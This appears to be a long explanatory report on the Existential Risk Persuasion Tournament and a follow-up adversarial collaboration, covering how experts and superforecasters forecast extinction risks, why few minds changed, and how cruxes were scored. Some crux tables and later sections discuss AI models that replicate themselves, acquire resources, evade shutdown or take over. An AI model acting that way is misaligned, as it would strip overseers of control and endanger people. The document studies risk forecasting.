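The tournament had four stages. Participants first made forecasts alone. They then joined teams made up only of superforecasters or only of experts from all the fields, and revised their forecasts after discussion. Next, the organisers merged these into mixed teams, and participants revised again. Finally, each team looked at other teams' forecasts and made any last changes. At every stage, participants wrote down their reasons, which Karger recalls came to more than five million words.

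All participants answered the main questions, which asked for the probability of catastrophe and of extinction by 2030, 2050 and 2100. Each also received a random selection from 45 shorter-range questions, on subjects such as the cost of the largest AI training run, and could answer more.

Phil Tetlock's research team told applicants in its recruitment form, *Expression of interest for the Hybrid Forecasting-Persuasion Tournament*, that they would compete both on accuracy and on how persuasive their reasons were. The organisers could score the nearer questions against events. Outcomes in 2100 would come too late to award prizes, so for the distant questions they used reciprocal scoring, which rewards people for predicting other skilled forecasters' answers. To judge persuasiveness, teammates voted on who had written the most useful comments and explanations, and the winners received cash.

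Some readers suspected that the prizes biased the forecasts downward, because nobody can collect a reward after human extinction. Astral Codex Ten argues that this explains little. Most of the money was for persuading others, guessing their forecasts, or predicting lesser events such as a small pandemic, and a participant had almost nothing to gain by reporting 0.4% instead of 3%. The persuasion prizes relied on teammates' votes for useful comments, and until the third stage all of a participant's teammates came from the same group. A participant could therefore do well without changing the mind of anyone in the other group.

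### What the two groups forecast

The table gives the median forecasts for 2100. For a particular cause, "experts" means the specialists in that cause. The last column shows the experts' median divided by the superforecasters' median.

| Event by 2100 | Experts | Superforecasters | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe from any cause | 20% | 9% | 2.2 |
| Catastrophe caused by AI | 12% | 2.13% | 5.6 |
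| Extinction from any cause | 6% | 1% | 6 |
| Extinction caused by AI | 3% | 0.38% | 7.9 |
| Extinction caused by nuclear war | 0.55% | 0.074% | 7.4 |
| Extinction from non-human causes, such as asteroids | 0.004% | 0.004% | 1 |

In percentage points, the groups disagreed most about AI. The Forecasting Research Institute described them as most similar on nuclear war, and their estimates of the risk of nuclear extinction were only half a percentage point apart. As a ratio, however, that difference is nearly as large as the one for extinction from AI.

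The superforecasters put the probability of extinction from an engineered pathogen at only 0.01%. A commenter on the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement was surprised that this made nuclear war seven times as likely as an engineered pathogen to end humanity, since Ord had rated pathogens about thirty times as dangerous as nuclear war. So the superforecasters gave lower estimates than Ord and also disagreed with him about which dangers were greatest.

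The superforecasters' ranking of risks also depended on whether the question was about catastrophe or extinction. They gave nuclear war a 4% chance of causing a catastrophe, almost twice their figure for AI, but thought AI was about five times as likely to cause extinction. Astral Codex Ten suggests that this is because an AI could deliberately hunt for survivors, whereas people in bunkers or on remote islands would probably survive a nuclear war, and even the worst pandemic might miss some isolated communities.

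Dividing each group's extinction estimate by its matching catastrophe estimate gives a rough probability that a catastrophe would kill everyone. It is rough because the median forecaster on one question may not be the median forecaster on the other. For all causes together, the result is 30% for experts and 11% for superforecasters. The sixfold gap on extinction therefore comes partly from the chance of a catastrophe, where experts were 2.2 times as high, and partly from the chance that it would kill everyone, where they were 2.7 times as high. For AI, most of the disagreement was over whether it would cause a catastrophe at all. Experts were 5.6 times as high on that question, but only 1.4 times as high on whether an AI catastrophe would kill everyone.

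The superforecasters' median forecasts for extinction from AI, nuclear war, engineered pathogens and non-human causes add up to 0.47%, less than half of their 1% median for extinction from any cause. Some of the difference may come from dangers that nobody had named. But the medians for separate risks also need not add up to the median for the total. Suppose one of three forecasters sees a 3% risk from AI and none from war, another sees a 3% risk from war and none from AI, and the third sees no risk from either. The median is zero for each danger, but 3% for the two together.

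### Agreement where there was a record

Karger, who had thought experts might be more worried about everything, found it interesting that the two groups gave identical figures for asteroids and other natural hazards, where geology and astronomy supply a rate from the past. Astral Codex Ten observed the same pattern in other questions, with the groups largely agreeing on how much the climate would warm and how often the World Health Organization would declare an emergency. For large natural plagues, experts said 8% and superforecasters 4%. A crude count from past centuries would suggest about 20%, so both groups apparently expected modern medicine to reduce the risk considerably.

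This is decent evidence that the experts were not simply careless with small probabilities, because carelessness should have affected their asteroid estimates too. It does not show that their higher figures for AI and nuclear war were right. Both groups could look up how often asteroids hit Earth, but for AI they had to judge which past events, if any, were comparable.

The two groups disagreed only slightly about how quickly AI would improve. According to Karger, the experts' median date for an advanced AI system, defined by a long list of abilities, was 2046, and the superforecasters' was 2060. Experts expected AI to have written three *New York Times* bestsellers by 2038, and superforecasters by 2050. The groups' forecasts for three tests of AI performance in 2030 hardly differed. A gap of twelve or fourteen years is unlikely to explain an eightfold gap in their estimates of risk by 2100.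 FRI also asked superforecasters to suppose that artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly a system as capable as a person across most tasks) would exist by 2070. Their median for extinction rose from 0.38% to 1%, which was still a third of the experts' figure without that assumption.

But two people can agree on when AI will pass a list of tests and still have very different ideas of what that AI could do. Experts gave a 25% chance that the world economy would grow by more than 15% in some year before 2100, while superforecasters gave 2% to 3%. In Astral Codex Ten, the superforecaster Peter McCluskey guessed that about half of the disagreement over AI's impact came from different ideas of how powerful AI would become this century.

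The written debates covered many of the same points. FRI's research assistants read them and found that the more worried participants expected fast progress, doubted that developers could make AI systems share human values, and thought people would keep using powerful systems anyway. The less worried expected regulation or a shortage of data to slow progress, and trusted people not to use plainly dangerous systems. Karger warns that this summary reflects the organisers' own interpretation of a very large amount of text.

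### Spread within the groups

A commenter on the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement thought the published 95% confidence intervals for total extinction risk looked oddly narrow. The upper end was only about twice the lower end for superforecasters, and about five times for the generalists who studied existential risk. These intervals show the sampling uncertainty in each group's median, so they give little information about how much individuals differed.

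When 88 answers are sorted by size, a 95% interval for the median runs from roughly the 35th answer to the 54th, so it would stay the same even if the lowest 34 answers were all zero and the highest 34 were all 90%. With 29 AI experts, the interval runs from roughly the tenth answer to the twentieth. People also tend to round to figures such as 1%, which narrows the interval further.

Individual views varied widely around the medians. One participant put the risk of extinction from AI at 22%, more than seven times the AI experts' median of 3%. A member of another participant's team maintained that existential catastrophe could not happen unless God decided to end the world. The views of experts and superforecasters certainly overlapped. McCluskey, for example, was a superforecaster who worried about AI more than most.

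### One outlook behind many forecasts

The Forecasting Research Institute reported that people who gave high figures for AI also tended to give high figures for biological risks and nuclear war. This casts some doubt on whether each forecast draws on knowledge of its subject. If someone fears AI because of what they know about neural networks, we shouldn't be able to infer much about their view of nuclear deterrence from their AI forecast.

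Karger suggests that people may differ in how fragile they think the world is and in whether they expect governments to respond well to danger. Such a general belief would raise or lower all of a person's forecasts together. The experts' higher forecasts for AI and nuclear war would then not be two separate pieces of evidence against the superforecasters, because one difference in outlook could produce both. But the risks are also connected. Advanced AI might help someone make a pathogen, and a war between great powers might lead them to rush to build AI. A consistent forecaster who raised their estimate of one risk would have some reason to raise the others, so the correlation between forecasts does not have to reflect a general outlook.

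### Why so few people changed their minds

The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) reported that few minds changed, even among the most active participants. Karger and colleagues wrote in their 2025 journal article on the tournament that neither side had materially moved the other after four months of discussion. FRI went back to some of the forecasters in May 2023, after the releases of ChatGPT and GPT-4, and Astral Codex Ten says that most of them kept their original views.

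In the 2025 article, Karger and colleagues blame the habit of looking for confirming evidence, which they say has more influence when no result is due soon. As evidence, they note that the participants most worried about AI gave extreme forecasts for the long range but not for the short range, and overestimated how high other people's long-range forecasts would be.

Both observations fit the theory, but the first also fits a more innocent explanation, which Karger gives in the interview. People at the start of a curve cannot easily tell whether it will stay nearly flat or climb steeply. Suppose one forecaster expects some measure of AI's power to grow by 3% a year and another expects 6%. After two years their forecasts differ by only about 6%, but after 78 years the second is more than nine times the first. They would agree about 2024 and disagree sharply about 2100 even if both were candid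 and unbiased. The second observation is better evidence of a slanted view, since it compares what people believed about others with what those others said. But it concerns only the most worried participants, so it can't show whether the sceptics searched for evidence any more fairly.

Participants often gave more mundane explanations. The contest was long, at four months, and one participant noted that by the time superforecasters and experts met, people had already been at it for months and the organisers no longer required them to post on the forum. Another, commenting on the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement, had needed about 90 minutes for a single early forecast on pandemics. Feedback often took more than a week to arrive, by which time this person had forgotten the reasoning and had to work from notes. The same commenter said that other people's notes looked hastily written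 and described teammates as "a dozen of mostly anonymous usernames".

The debates also happened almost entirely in writing. One participant had often learned from conversations with people who held other views, but could not remember ever learning from a comment thread with replies hours or days apart, and kept wanting to set up calls. Another wondered whether strong team identities had encouraged "tribal stubbornness", though they thought that the experts' bias towards high figures and the superforecasters' bias towards low ones mattered more than fatigue.

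McCluskey complained that the discussion was spread over too many questions. There were 59, and the organisers asked participants to concentrate on at least 15 assigned to them. McCluskey would have preferred to spend the time on a few decisive points, such as how suddenly AI might go from human to superhuman ability, and thought that most of the useful persuasion was over within a couple of weeks.

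In Astral Codex Ten, McCluskey describes an exchange with a sceptical participant who thought it a great mystery how an AI could ever understand causes and effects. After McCluskey pointed them to the work of Judea Pearl, a computer scientist who developed a mathematics of causation, the participant began to think the problem might be solvable. McCluskey suspected that the participant had other objections that the two never discussed. Many superforecasters saw the latest AI progress as another round of hype and remembered that the internet had done less for economic growth than its enthusiasts predicted, an argument McCluskey had not expected to have to answer.

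The quality of the discussion varied. One participant saw colleagues give an event a higher probability of happening by 2030 than by 2050, which is impossible, and saw one estimate that fewer than 100 people would ever live in the future. Another said only about one in three team members took part in discussion. A third participant disagreed and thought the best exchanges came in the later stages.

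About 51% of the experts dropped out before the end, compared with 19% of the superforecasters. That left about 39 experts and 72 superforecasters, so superforecasters outnumbered experts by nearly two to one in the final stages, when the groups were supposed to be learning from each other.

FRI reported that the most active participants mostly did not converge, which is evidence against thin engagement being the whole explanation. It is not conclusive, because those participants still had to work through the same forum and the same long list of questions. The later adversarial collaboration on AI is a stronger test. Karger estimates that its participants spent 50 to 100 hours on that one subject, and they came to understand each other's arguments fairly well but changed their views very little. Better discussion would probably have improved the tournament, but there is little reason to think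 it would have closed an eightfold gap.

### Who the experts were

About 42% of the experts said they had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of superforecasters. Members of that movement try to find the most effective ways of doing good and have long treated AI as a leading threat. The experts were also more likely to have worked directly on existential risk for more than 200 hours in the previous year (44% compared with 11%). The gap between the two medians could therefore partly reflect a difference in views between this community and outsiders.

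Removing the attendees, who made up about 34 of the 80 experts (42 percent), could lower the median greatly or not at all. In the most extreme case, they gave the 34 highest answers, and removing them would move the median from about the 40th-lowest answer to about the 23rd-lowest. That drop could be enormous when answers range from one in a million to one in five. If attendees answered just like the other experts, removing them would change nothing. Comparing attendees with non-attendees in the same field would show which case is closer to the truth.

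The nuclear forecasts are hard to explain by community opinion alone. As a commenter on the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement pointed out, effective altruists usually rate nuclear extinction as unlikely, and Ord put the existential risk from nuclear war at 0.1%. The nuclear experts put the risk of extinction at 0.55%, even though extinction is a narrower outcome than existential catastrophe and their forecast covered a shorter period. Deference to Ord does not explain their higher figure.

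It is more plausible that participants deferred to earlier estimates on AI. The organisers gave them a list of seven, four of which were exactly 5%, and some people may have stayed close to that number. Karger remembers experts saying they were basing their forecasts on Ord's book. One participant recalled that perhaps an eighth of the group had copied the structure of a published estimate by the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith and filled in their own numbers. Earlier estimates can also keep forecasts low. The participant who put AI extinction at 22% suspected that others saw Ord's 10% as the highest respectable estimate and didn't want to go above it.

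Both groups were self-selected. Karger thinks the most worried experts may have stayed away because they would rather reduce the risks than spend 50 hours forecasting them. Three superforecasters told Karger they were declining because they thought the experts were wrong and the subject would bore them. Their absence would have made the participating superforecasters look more worried than superforecasters in general. Karger is somewhat reassured that the experts' estimates resemble those in earlier surveys of experts, but this reassurance is limited because the earlier respondents were also volunteers.

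Another commenter on the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement suggested that joining such a tournament is normal for a superforecaster but eccentric for a virologist. The experts who signed up may therefore have been unusually open to strange ideas, including the idea that AI could kill everyone. The commenter proposed recruiting academics from unrelated fields, whose time is equally valuable but who have no prior attachment to the subject. If they also gave high forecasts, willingness to take part would seem to explain the experts' high forecasts better than expertise does.

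### The reviewers' criticisms

The Unjournal, which publishes evaluations of research outside the usual journal process, released two reviews of FRI's working paper on the tournament: *Evaluation 1 of "Forecasting Existential Risks"* (2024) at the end of July 2024 and *Evaluation 2 of "Forecasting Existential Risks"* (2024) a few days later. *Deep Analysis* lists the reviews' main points and compares the reviews with the two versions of the paper. An AI model wrote it at The Unjournal's request, and nobody has verified it, so it is a guide to the topics the reviews cover but not a reliable judgement of the paper.

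The reviewers made several statistical criticisms. They said that the confidence intervals did not properly capture uncertainty, which is fair if readers treat an interval around the median forecast as a range for the risk itself. They noted that the paper did not estimate measures of dependence, which would show how closely people's forecasts of different risks moved together, and whether closely enough to support the idea of a general outlook. They also objected to the lack of formal statistical tests and to the way FRI combined forecasts.

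The reviewers also criticised the lack of training for participants. They asked whether the choice of experts was reasonable, whether the list of earlier estimates had anchored people, and how researchers should elicit probabilities of very rare events at all. The last question has some merit, because in FRI's accompanying survey, members of the public gave far lower figures when asked for odds instead of percentages.

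They also raised attrition bias. Suppose five experts forecast 1%, 2%, 3%, 6% and 10%, and the two with the lowest forecasts then leave. The median rises from 3% to 6% even though nobody has changed their mind. Departures can also hide real changes of mind. Because half of the experts had left by the end, a comparison of early and late medians is only reliable if it follows the same people throughout.

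According to *Deep Analysis*, the organisers did not reply in writing to the reviews. It concludes that the 2025 journal version made more of the data available but did not add the analysis of attrition or the further statistical tests. The Unjournal's staff shared these conclusions in a comment on the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement, and acknowledged that the AI model or the reviewers might be mistaken, or that the changes might have been unnecessary.

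### Using two sets of numbers

FRI's organisers did not present either median as correct, and Karger objects to the common assumption that the truth must lie between them. Both groups' estimates could be far too high if people can't tell a one-in-a-million risk from a 1% risk, which hardly any research has tested. They could also be too low if both groups have missed something about a new technology.

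The questions resolved so far do not show whether experts or superforecasters have more accurate estimates of existential risk. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reports that the two groups did about equally well overall on 38 questions, and its *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports no correlation between accuracy on such questions and beliefs about existential risk. Participants who were better at predicting other people's forecasts gave lower estimates of every risk, but that is a different skill from predicting events.

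Karger recommends that anyone who has to make a decision in the meantime try both groups' estimates and see whether the decision changes. With eight billion people alive, a programme that halved the risk of extinction from AI by 2100 would save 120 million lives in expectation on the experts' median and about 15 million on the superforecasters'. Either figure would justify a very large budget, so the disagreement hardly affects whether to fund the programme. It matters much more if the programme competes for money with one that reduces the risk of nuclear war.

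In surveys before and after the tournament, FRI asked participants how they would divide an extra $10,000, or the time of 100 new researchers, among the various risks. Both groups gave AI the largest share. FRI also asked them to divide $50 billion in a hypothetical world where nobody was yet spending anything on these risks. Experts again put AI first. Superforecasters did too before the tournament, but by the end they put nuclear war first.

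## Adversarial collaboration on AI risk

In April and May 2023, FRI had a small group of people debate one subject, AI risk, for eight weeks in moderated conversations. The XPT had lacked these conditions. The method, *adversarial collaboration*, requires opponents to describe each other's views fairly and to say in advance what evidence would change their minds. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues report the results in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024).

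### The participants and their task

FRI picked nine superforecasters and two domain experts from the XPT as "sceptics". All 11 had put the risk of extinction from AI below 1% and had explained their forecasts well. The "concerned" group was made up of 11 AI safety researchers and generalist researchers who knew the subject, and FRI expected each to give a figure above 10%. To find them, FRI started with recommendations from staff at Open Philanthropy, the foundation that paid for the study. Because FRI chose people for their opinions, neither group's median represents the views of superforecasters or AI experts in general.

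Both groups forecast the probability that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. An existential catastrophe meant human extinction, or a collapse that kept either the population below 1 million or world output below $1 trillion a year for at least a million years.

Participants argued on an online forum and held a video call every two weeks with someone from the other group, in which each had to summarise the other's position. The median sceptic worked for 80 hours and the median concerned participant for 31, partly because the sceptics had extra reading on the case for concern and three question-and-answer sessions with specialists, including one from Google DeepMind. The concerned group had no equivalent reading or sessions on the case for scepticism.

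### How far the forecasts moved

The sceptics' median rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%. The debate contributed little to this small convergence. Six concerned participants lowered their forecasts and none raised theirs, but three of the six attributed the change to the policy response to AI, which governments and the public had begun to take more seriously after the release of GPT-4. One of those three went from 60% to 30%, which may account for much of the fall in the group's mean. Among the sceptics, five raised their forecasts, four lowered them and one corrected a typing error, but their mean fell from 0.54% to 0.46%.

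Participants in other adversarial collaborations report more change in beliefs. In *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, about 34% of participants said beliefs had changed, 24% said they had not, and 41% said it was complicated. But scientists in such projects can often run an experiment together, which is not possible for questions about the year 2100.

FRI's choice of participants also made large changes less likely, because the sceptics had already spent four months in the XPT without becoming worried. This study can't show whether a superforecaster who had never heard the arguments would respond differently.

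### Whether they understood each other

The first of the four explanations FRI tested was poor engagement. At the end, FRI asked everyone to name the three best arguments on each side, and the two groups' lists largely matched. For the sceptics' side, both groups reported that extinction would take many unlikely steps, that killing everyone is hard, and that the case for danger is mostly theoretical. For the concerned side, both reported that *alignment*, making AI systems pursue the goals people intend, is technically difficult, and that competition may make developers careless. The main difference was that sceptics often named simple precaution as a good argument for concern, while the concerned group seldom did.

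Rosenberg and colleagues call this "moderate" evidence against poor engagement in their summary and "strong" evidence in their conclusion. "Moderate" seems right, because someone can recite an argument correctly without seeing why anyone finds it convincing, and three of the 11 concerned participants were dissatisfied with the other group. Still, it is hard to argue that the sceptics just hadn't heard the case.

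### Cruxes and the value of information

A second possibility was that the groups disagreed because they expected different things to happen in the next few years. If so, events would settle the disagreement. FRI asked participants for *cruxes*, questions whose answers would be known by 2030 and would change their forecasts for 2100. Participants and organisers came up with about 250 ideas between them. Participants then spent about ten minutes on each of 33 questions and about an hour on each of four more, one of which covered the period to 2070.

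For each crux, participants estimated the chance of a yes and the risk of catastrophe if the answer was yes. FRI worked out the risk after a no, using the rule that a person's possible future forecasts, weighted by their probabilities, must average back to the present forecast:

P(catastrophe) = P(yes) × P(catastrophe | yes) + P(no) × P(catastrophe | no)

Rosenberg and colleagues give the example of a concerned participant who starts with a forecast of 25%, thinks a crux has a 20% chance of resolving yes, and would lower that forecast to 6.2% after a yes. The yes branch contributes 0.2 × 6.2 = 1.24 points to the original 25. The no branch contributes the other 23.76, so the forecast after a no is 23.76 / 0.8 = 29.7%. A yes would therefore lower the forecast by 18.8 points, while a no, which is more likely, would raise it by 4.7.

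If the two branches averaged to more than 25%, the participant would expect to become more worried later, and so should raise the forecast now. One sceptic noticed this problem in their own forecast during a call. They thought there was about an even chance that events in the next seven years would change it, almost certainly upwards, so they concluded it was too low and multiplied it by ten.

*Value of information* measures how much someone expects to learn from an answer. FRI defines it as the expected improvement in their logarithmic score. For a person who moves from p to r, the improvement, judged by the new forecast, is

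r ln(r/p) + (1 − r) ln((1 − r)/(1 − p))

In the example, this is 0.123 for the fall to 6.2% and 0.006 for the rise to 29.7%. Weighting them by 20% and 80% gives 0.029. An oracle who revealed whether the catastrophe would happen would be worth 0.562 to the same person, so the crux is worth about 5% as much. That percentage was typical of concerned participants' most informative questions. For the median sceptic, the figure was 9.5%, but of a much smaller total, because someone who puts the risk at 0.1% expects to learn little even from an oracle.

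These percentages probably overstate how useful the questions are. Choosing each person's best result from more than thirty quick forecasts will select some that they would revise after more thought. For example, one question asked whether AI would cause two escalating disasters before 2030. In the ten-minute version, the median concerned participant put the risk at 37% if the answer was yes. In the one-hour version, the figure was 17%, so the same event now lowered concern instead of raising it.

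The table gives median answers for six of the cruxes. Each figure is a separate median, so the numbers in a row may not average to the group's starting forecast.

| Crux, by 2030 | Chance of yes: concerned | Chance of yes: sceptics | Risk after yes / no: concerned | Risk after yes / no: sceptics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluators find that AI can replicate, acquire resources and evade shutdown | 25% | 1% | 25% / 22.8% | 1% / 0.10% |
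| Three of five named alignment researchers halve their risk estimates | 20% | 3% | 6% / 32.4% | 0.10% / 0.10% |
| The XPT superforecasters' median for AI risk reaches 5% | 30% | 5% | 28% / 16.7% | 1% / 0.02% |
| Two major powers are officially at war for a year | 11.5% | 2% | 40% / 18.9% | 0.20% / 0.12% |
| AI solves one of a list of famous mathematical problems | 10% | 20% | 20% / 23.8% | 0.12% / 0.10% |
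| The US requires testing of AI before deployment | 80% | 10% | 21% / 21% | 0.10% / 0.10% |

The groups disagreed sharply about whether the US would require testing, but knowing the answer had no value to the median member of either group. Knowing whether US economic growth would average 4% a year had no value to them either. A very uncertain question can be useless as a crux if its answer wouldn't change anyone's forecast. In an example from *adversarial collab*, the Forecasting Research Institute's data package for the study, a participant called Eve gives major AI cyberattacks a 15% chance but puts the risk of catastrophe at 3% whether or not they happen.

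Each group's most informative question for 2030 was whether people like themselves would change their minds. Rosenberg and colleagues suspect this was because people whose reasoning participants trusted would probably have a good reason for becoming more or less worried, not because participants simply planned to follow the crowd. The median sceptic did not trust alignment researchers in this way at all.

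### Why the best crux would close so little of the gap

The question whose answer would most reduce the disagreement between the two sides was whether METR or a similar group would conclude by the end of 2030 that leading AI models could plan their own replication, acquire resources and avoid being shut down outside the laboratory. METR, formerly called ARC Evals, tests AI systems for dangerous abilities.

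Rosenberg and colleagues calculated the effect on each of the 121 pairs of one sceptic and one concerned participant. In the middle pair, the sceptic has the alias Blake and the concerned participant is Yael.

| | Risk now | Chance of yes | Risk after yes | Risk after no |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blake | 0.20% | 15% | 0.22% | 0.196% |
| Yael | 22.9% | 31.5% | 30.5% | 19.4% |

The gap between the pair would widen from 22.7 percentage points to about 30 if the question resolves yes, and narrow to 19.2 if it resolves no. FRI weights these outcomes using a 22% probability of yes, based on the geometric mean of the pair's odds. This gives an expected gap of 21.7 points, about one point less than the current gap. On the logarithmic scale that Rosenberg and colleagues use to measure disagreement, the reduction is 5.35%.

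The reduction is small largely because of the averaging rule. If Blake and Yael agreed on the chance of a yes, and Yael remained the more worried after either answer, the expected gap in percentage points would not change, because each would expect to end up on average where they began. Using Yael's 31.5% probability of a yes, the expected gap is still 22.7 points, and using Blake's 15%, it is 20.9. A crux can therefore close a large gap only if two people disagree strongly about whether something will happen and broadly agree about what it would mean.

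Rosenberg and colleagues describe an imaginary pair who meet both conditions. Alice puts the risk at 1% and Bob at 40%. Both think catastrophe is 90% likely if AI causes explosive economic growth by 2030 and less than 1% likely otherwise. They disagree about the chance of that growth, which Alice puts at 1% and Bob at 44%. By 2030 they would know whether it had happened and would agree almost completely about the risk. Among the real participants, the growth question had the opposite effect. The concerned group's median probability of growth above 15% in some year by 2070 was 43% and the sceptics' was 2%, with no overlap between the groups. Across both groups, ten people thought such growth would be a sign of greater risk, eight of lower risk and four of neither. Some reasoned that AI productive enough to transform the economy would be dangerous, while others reasoned that people must have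 learned to control it.

A sceptic's low starting estimate also limits how much they can expect it to change. Someone who puts the risk at 0.1% cannot, without contradicting themselves, see more than a 10% chance of later putting it above 1%, because that possibility alone would push the average of their expected future estimates above 0.1%. Most of the expected convergence on the METR question comes from the more likely case, in which evaluators find nothing and the concerned group becomes slightly less worried.

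Resolving the question about alignment researchers would probably increase disagreement. Riley, who is concerned, puts the risk at 30%, and would lower that to 15% if the researchers halved their estimates or raise it to 33.8% if they didn't. Claire, a sceptic at 0.0000001%, would keep the same estimate either way. Both think the researchers probably won't halve their estimates, so Riley and Claire can expect to disagree more in 2030 than in 2023.

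### Conditional trees

Participants considered the cruxes one at a time, but several surprises together might change a forecast far more than any one of them. In August 2024 the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) published *Conditional Trees*, a study of a method for generating questions, with AI risk as its test case. FRI used forecasts from AI experts to build a tree of conditional probabilities, aiming to find the questions most informative about the risk. The adversarial collaboration had already drawn on some of those experts' ideas in its search for cruxes.

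In a conditional tree, each forecast assumes the answers further up its branch. Suppose an expert gives a 30% chance that AI will do most AI research by 2030. If it does, they give a 40% chance that evaluators will find the abilities in the METR question, and if it doesn't, 10%. They put the risk of catastrophe at 40% if both happen, 20% if only the first does, 15% if only the second does and 5% if neither does. Their overall risk is 12.6%. Learning only that AI will do most AI research would raise it to 28%, learning only that evaluators will find the abilities would raise it to 31%, and learning both would raise it to 40%.

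Unlike single cruxes, the tree shows how questions overlap. The automation makes the evaluators' finding more likely, so someone who already knows about the automation learns less from the finding than they would otherwise. Because of this overlap, nobody can estimate how much disagreement will remain in 2030 by adding up the 5% reductions from several cruxes. But a tree with ten yes-or-no questions has 1,024 possible endings, most of them too unlikely for anyone to forecast with much confidence.

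### The cruxes by late 2026

Most of the questions remain open until 2030, but several already look different. In November 2026 a proof found with AI settled the Riemann hypothesis, one of the famous mathematical problems on FRI's list. If the study's panel agrees that AI supplied the key ideas, that question will resolve as yes. The sceptics had thought this outcome twice as likely as the concerned group had. By their own conditional forecasts, though, a yes should hardly affect either group's view of the risk, and the median concerned participant would be slightly less worried.

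The question about alignment researchers so far looks more likely to resolve as no. In November 2026, Paul Christiano, one of the five researchers it names, spoke of "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years" (Forbes Australia, "'Sock puppets'", November 2026). That does not sound as if his worry has halved, though a takeover need not be an existential catastrophe, and the question depends on three of the five researchers.

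Another crux was whether AI would forecast more accurately than a team of ten superforecasters in 2030. The concerned group put the probability at 33% and the sceptics at 19%. *AI forecasting in 2026* judged that leaked answers and statistical noise had not been ruled out as explanations for AI's claimed parity with superforecasters. More recently, Ben Wilson (December 2026), in "FutureEval Summer 2026 Results", reported a statistical tie between teams of ten professional forecasters and ten AI systems. That result makes it look considerably more likely than either group thought that AI will outperform such a team in 2030.

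The sceptics are ahead for now on testing. "The strongest AI bills yet" (Transformer, December 2026) describes three major proposals before Congress to regulate the most advanced AI, none of which is law. The METR question is still open. "AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure" (METR, November 2026) reports that public models succeed about half the time on tasks that take skilled people up to 27 hours. This measures general ability and doesn't establish that a model could copy itself and evade shutdown.

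Participants may not react to these events as they said they would. Concerned participants often expected particular AI policies to make little difference to their forecasts, yet within weeks three of them had lowered theirs because of the political response. All the changes of mind that Rosenberg and colleagues list happened during the study or soon after it. One sceptic kept lowering their estimate after the study formally ended, partly because they expected regulation to restrict open-source AI. FRI published only aliases, so outsiders cannot trace what the 22 participants think now.

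### Timing or danger

FRI's third explanation was that the groups had different longer-term expectations. Both thought AI would probably outperform people in more than 95% of economically relevant cognitive work by 2100, with the sceptics giving a 90% chance and the concerned group 88%. But they disagreed about when AI would displace humans as the main force determining the future. The concerned group's median answer was 2045, and the sceptics' was 2450. Three of the 11 sceptics answered "never".

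The sceptics gave several reasons for the long delay. AI might still need people for some important tasks that are hard to automate, as has happened with self-driving cars, and robots might lag behind software. The sceptics also gave a 20% chance, compared with the concerned group's 4%, that people would develop powerful AI by 2100 but not deploy it widely, because of its cost or a collective decision.

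At a participant's suggestion, FRI also asked about a broader set of bad outcomes from AI: extinction, the loss of half the world's population, or a fall in median well-being below 4 on a ten-point scale.

| At least one of these outcomes | Concerned | Sceptics |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 35% | 7.6% |
| Between 2100 and 2200 | 3% | 12% |
| Between 2200 and 3023 | 1% | 20% |
| At some point in the next 1,000 years | 40% | 30% |

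The gap almost disappears over a thousand years. Rosenberg and colleagues say that the sceptics spread their probability more evenly over the period. They do, compared with the concerned group, but the sceptics' figures still work out at 12 percentage points for the century after 2100 and about 2.4 per century after that. They too seem to expect a dangerous period, but a later and less dangerous one.

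The breakdown of outcomes before 2100 suggests that the two groups disagree about the kind of danger as well as the date. The concerned group's medians for the three kinds of extinction (through human misuse, by the AI's intention or by accident) add up to 15.5%, about two-thirds of the total for all six bad outcomes. The sceptics' medians for extinction add up to about 0.06%, less than a hundredth of their total, most of which comes from futures in which people survive but live badly. The sceptics gave very low well-being a higher probability than the concerned group did, at 6.5% against 3%. The figures for later centuries combine all the outcomes, so extinction may account for very little of the sceptics' 30%.

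The two groups also disagree about catastrophes short of extinction. When FRI asked how likely AI was to kill more than 60% of humanity within a five-year period before 2100, the concerned group's median was 32% and the sceptics' was 1%. Timing explains part of the gap, and at least one sceptic said their view would be substantially different for the 22nd century or later. But both groups give powerful AI the same chance of arriving by 2100, so they must also disagree about what it would do.

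Some of the 405-year gap between the two medians on the displacement question may come from different interpretations of its wording. A commenter on the Forecasting Research Institute's summary asked whether AI would have displaced humans if people followed the advice of AI systems that served their interests, or if people gradually turned themselves into artificial minds.

### Different starting points

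The remaining explanation was that the groups differ about more than AI. The sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly and theories about complicated events usually go wrong, while the concerned group started from what happened to other large mammals when humans arrived. Both accepted that extraordinary claims need extraordinary evidence, but they disagreed over whether the extraordinary claim was that AI would kill everyone or that people would keep living safely beside something more intelligent than themselves.

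One concerned participant, Teshi, described the difference between sceptics and concerned participants as "default-success" against "default-failure". A sceptic lists the things that must go wrong for humanity to die out. If there are five, each 30% likely given the earlier ones, the risk is 0.3⁵, or 0.24%. A concerned participant lists the things that must go right for humanity to survive. If there are five, each 80% likely given the earlier ones, the chance of survival is 0.8⁵, or 33%, and the risk is 67%. Neither calculation assumes an extreme probability for any single step. Most of the difference comes from which outcome each person thinks needs explaining, and no event before 2030 is likely to settle that.

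*Why They Disagree*, a study of arguments about AI risk on the Lex Fridman podcast, separates definitional, factual, causal and moral premises. These categories are more useful than "worldview", which can cover almost anything. Cruxes are useful for testing factual premises, such as whether an AI system can copy itself. The disagreement over economic growth was about a causal premise, since people who agreed that the growth had happened would still have disagreed about what it meant.

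The evidence for the worldview explanation is also weaker than for the others. Rosenberg and colleagues inferred it from the discussions and did not measure participants' views on anything unrelated to AI. They suggest testing whether the same people trust long theoretical arguments in other debates, and whether that trust correlates with accuracy. They also noticed that the sceptics were better at meeting deadlines and answering email, and wondered whether personality contributed to the disagreement.

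Sorting the 22 participants into two opposing worldviews oversimplifies their disagreement. By the end, the sceptics' own forecasts ranged from 0.0001% to 2%, a factor of 20,000, while the two groups' medians differed by a factor of about 170.

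## Expert panels and surveys on AI risk

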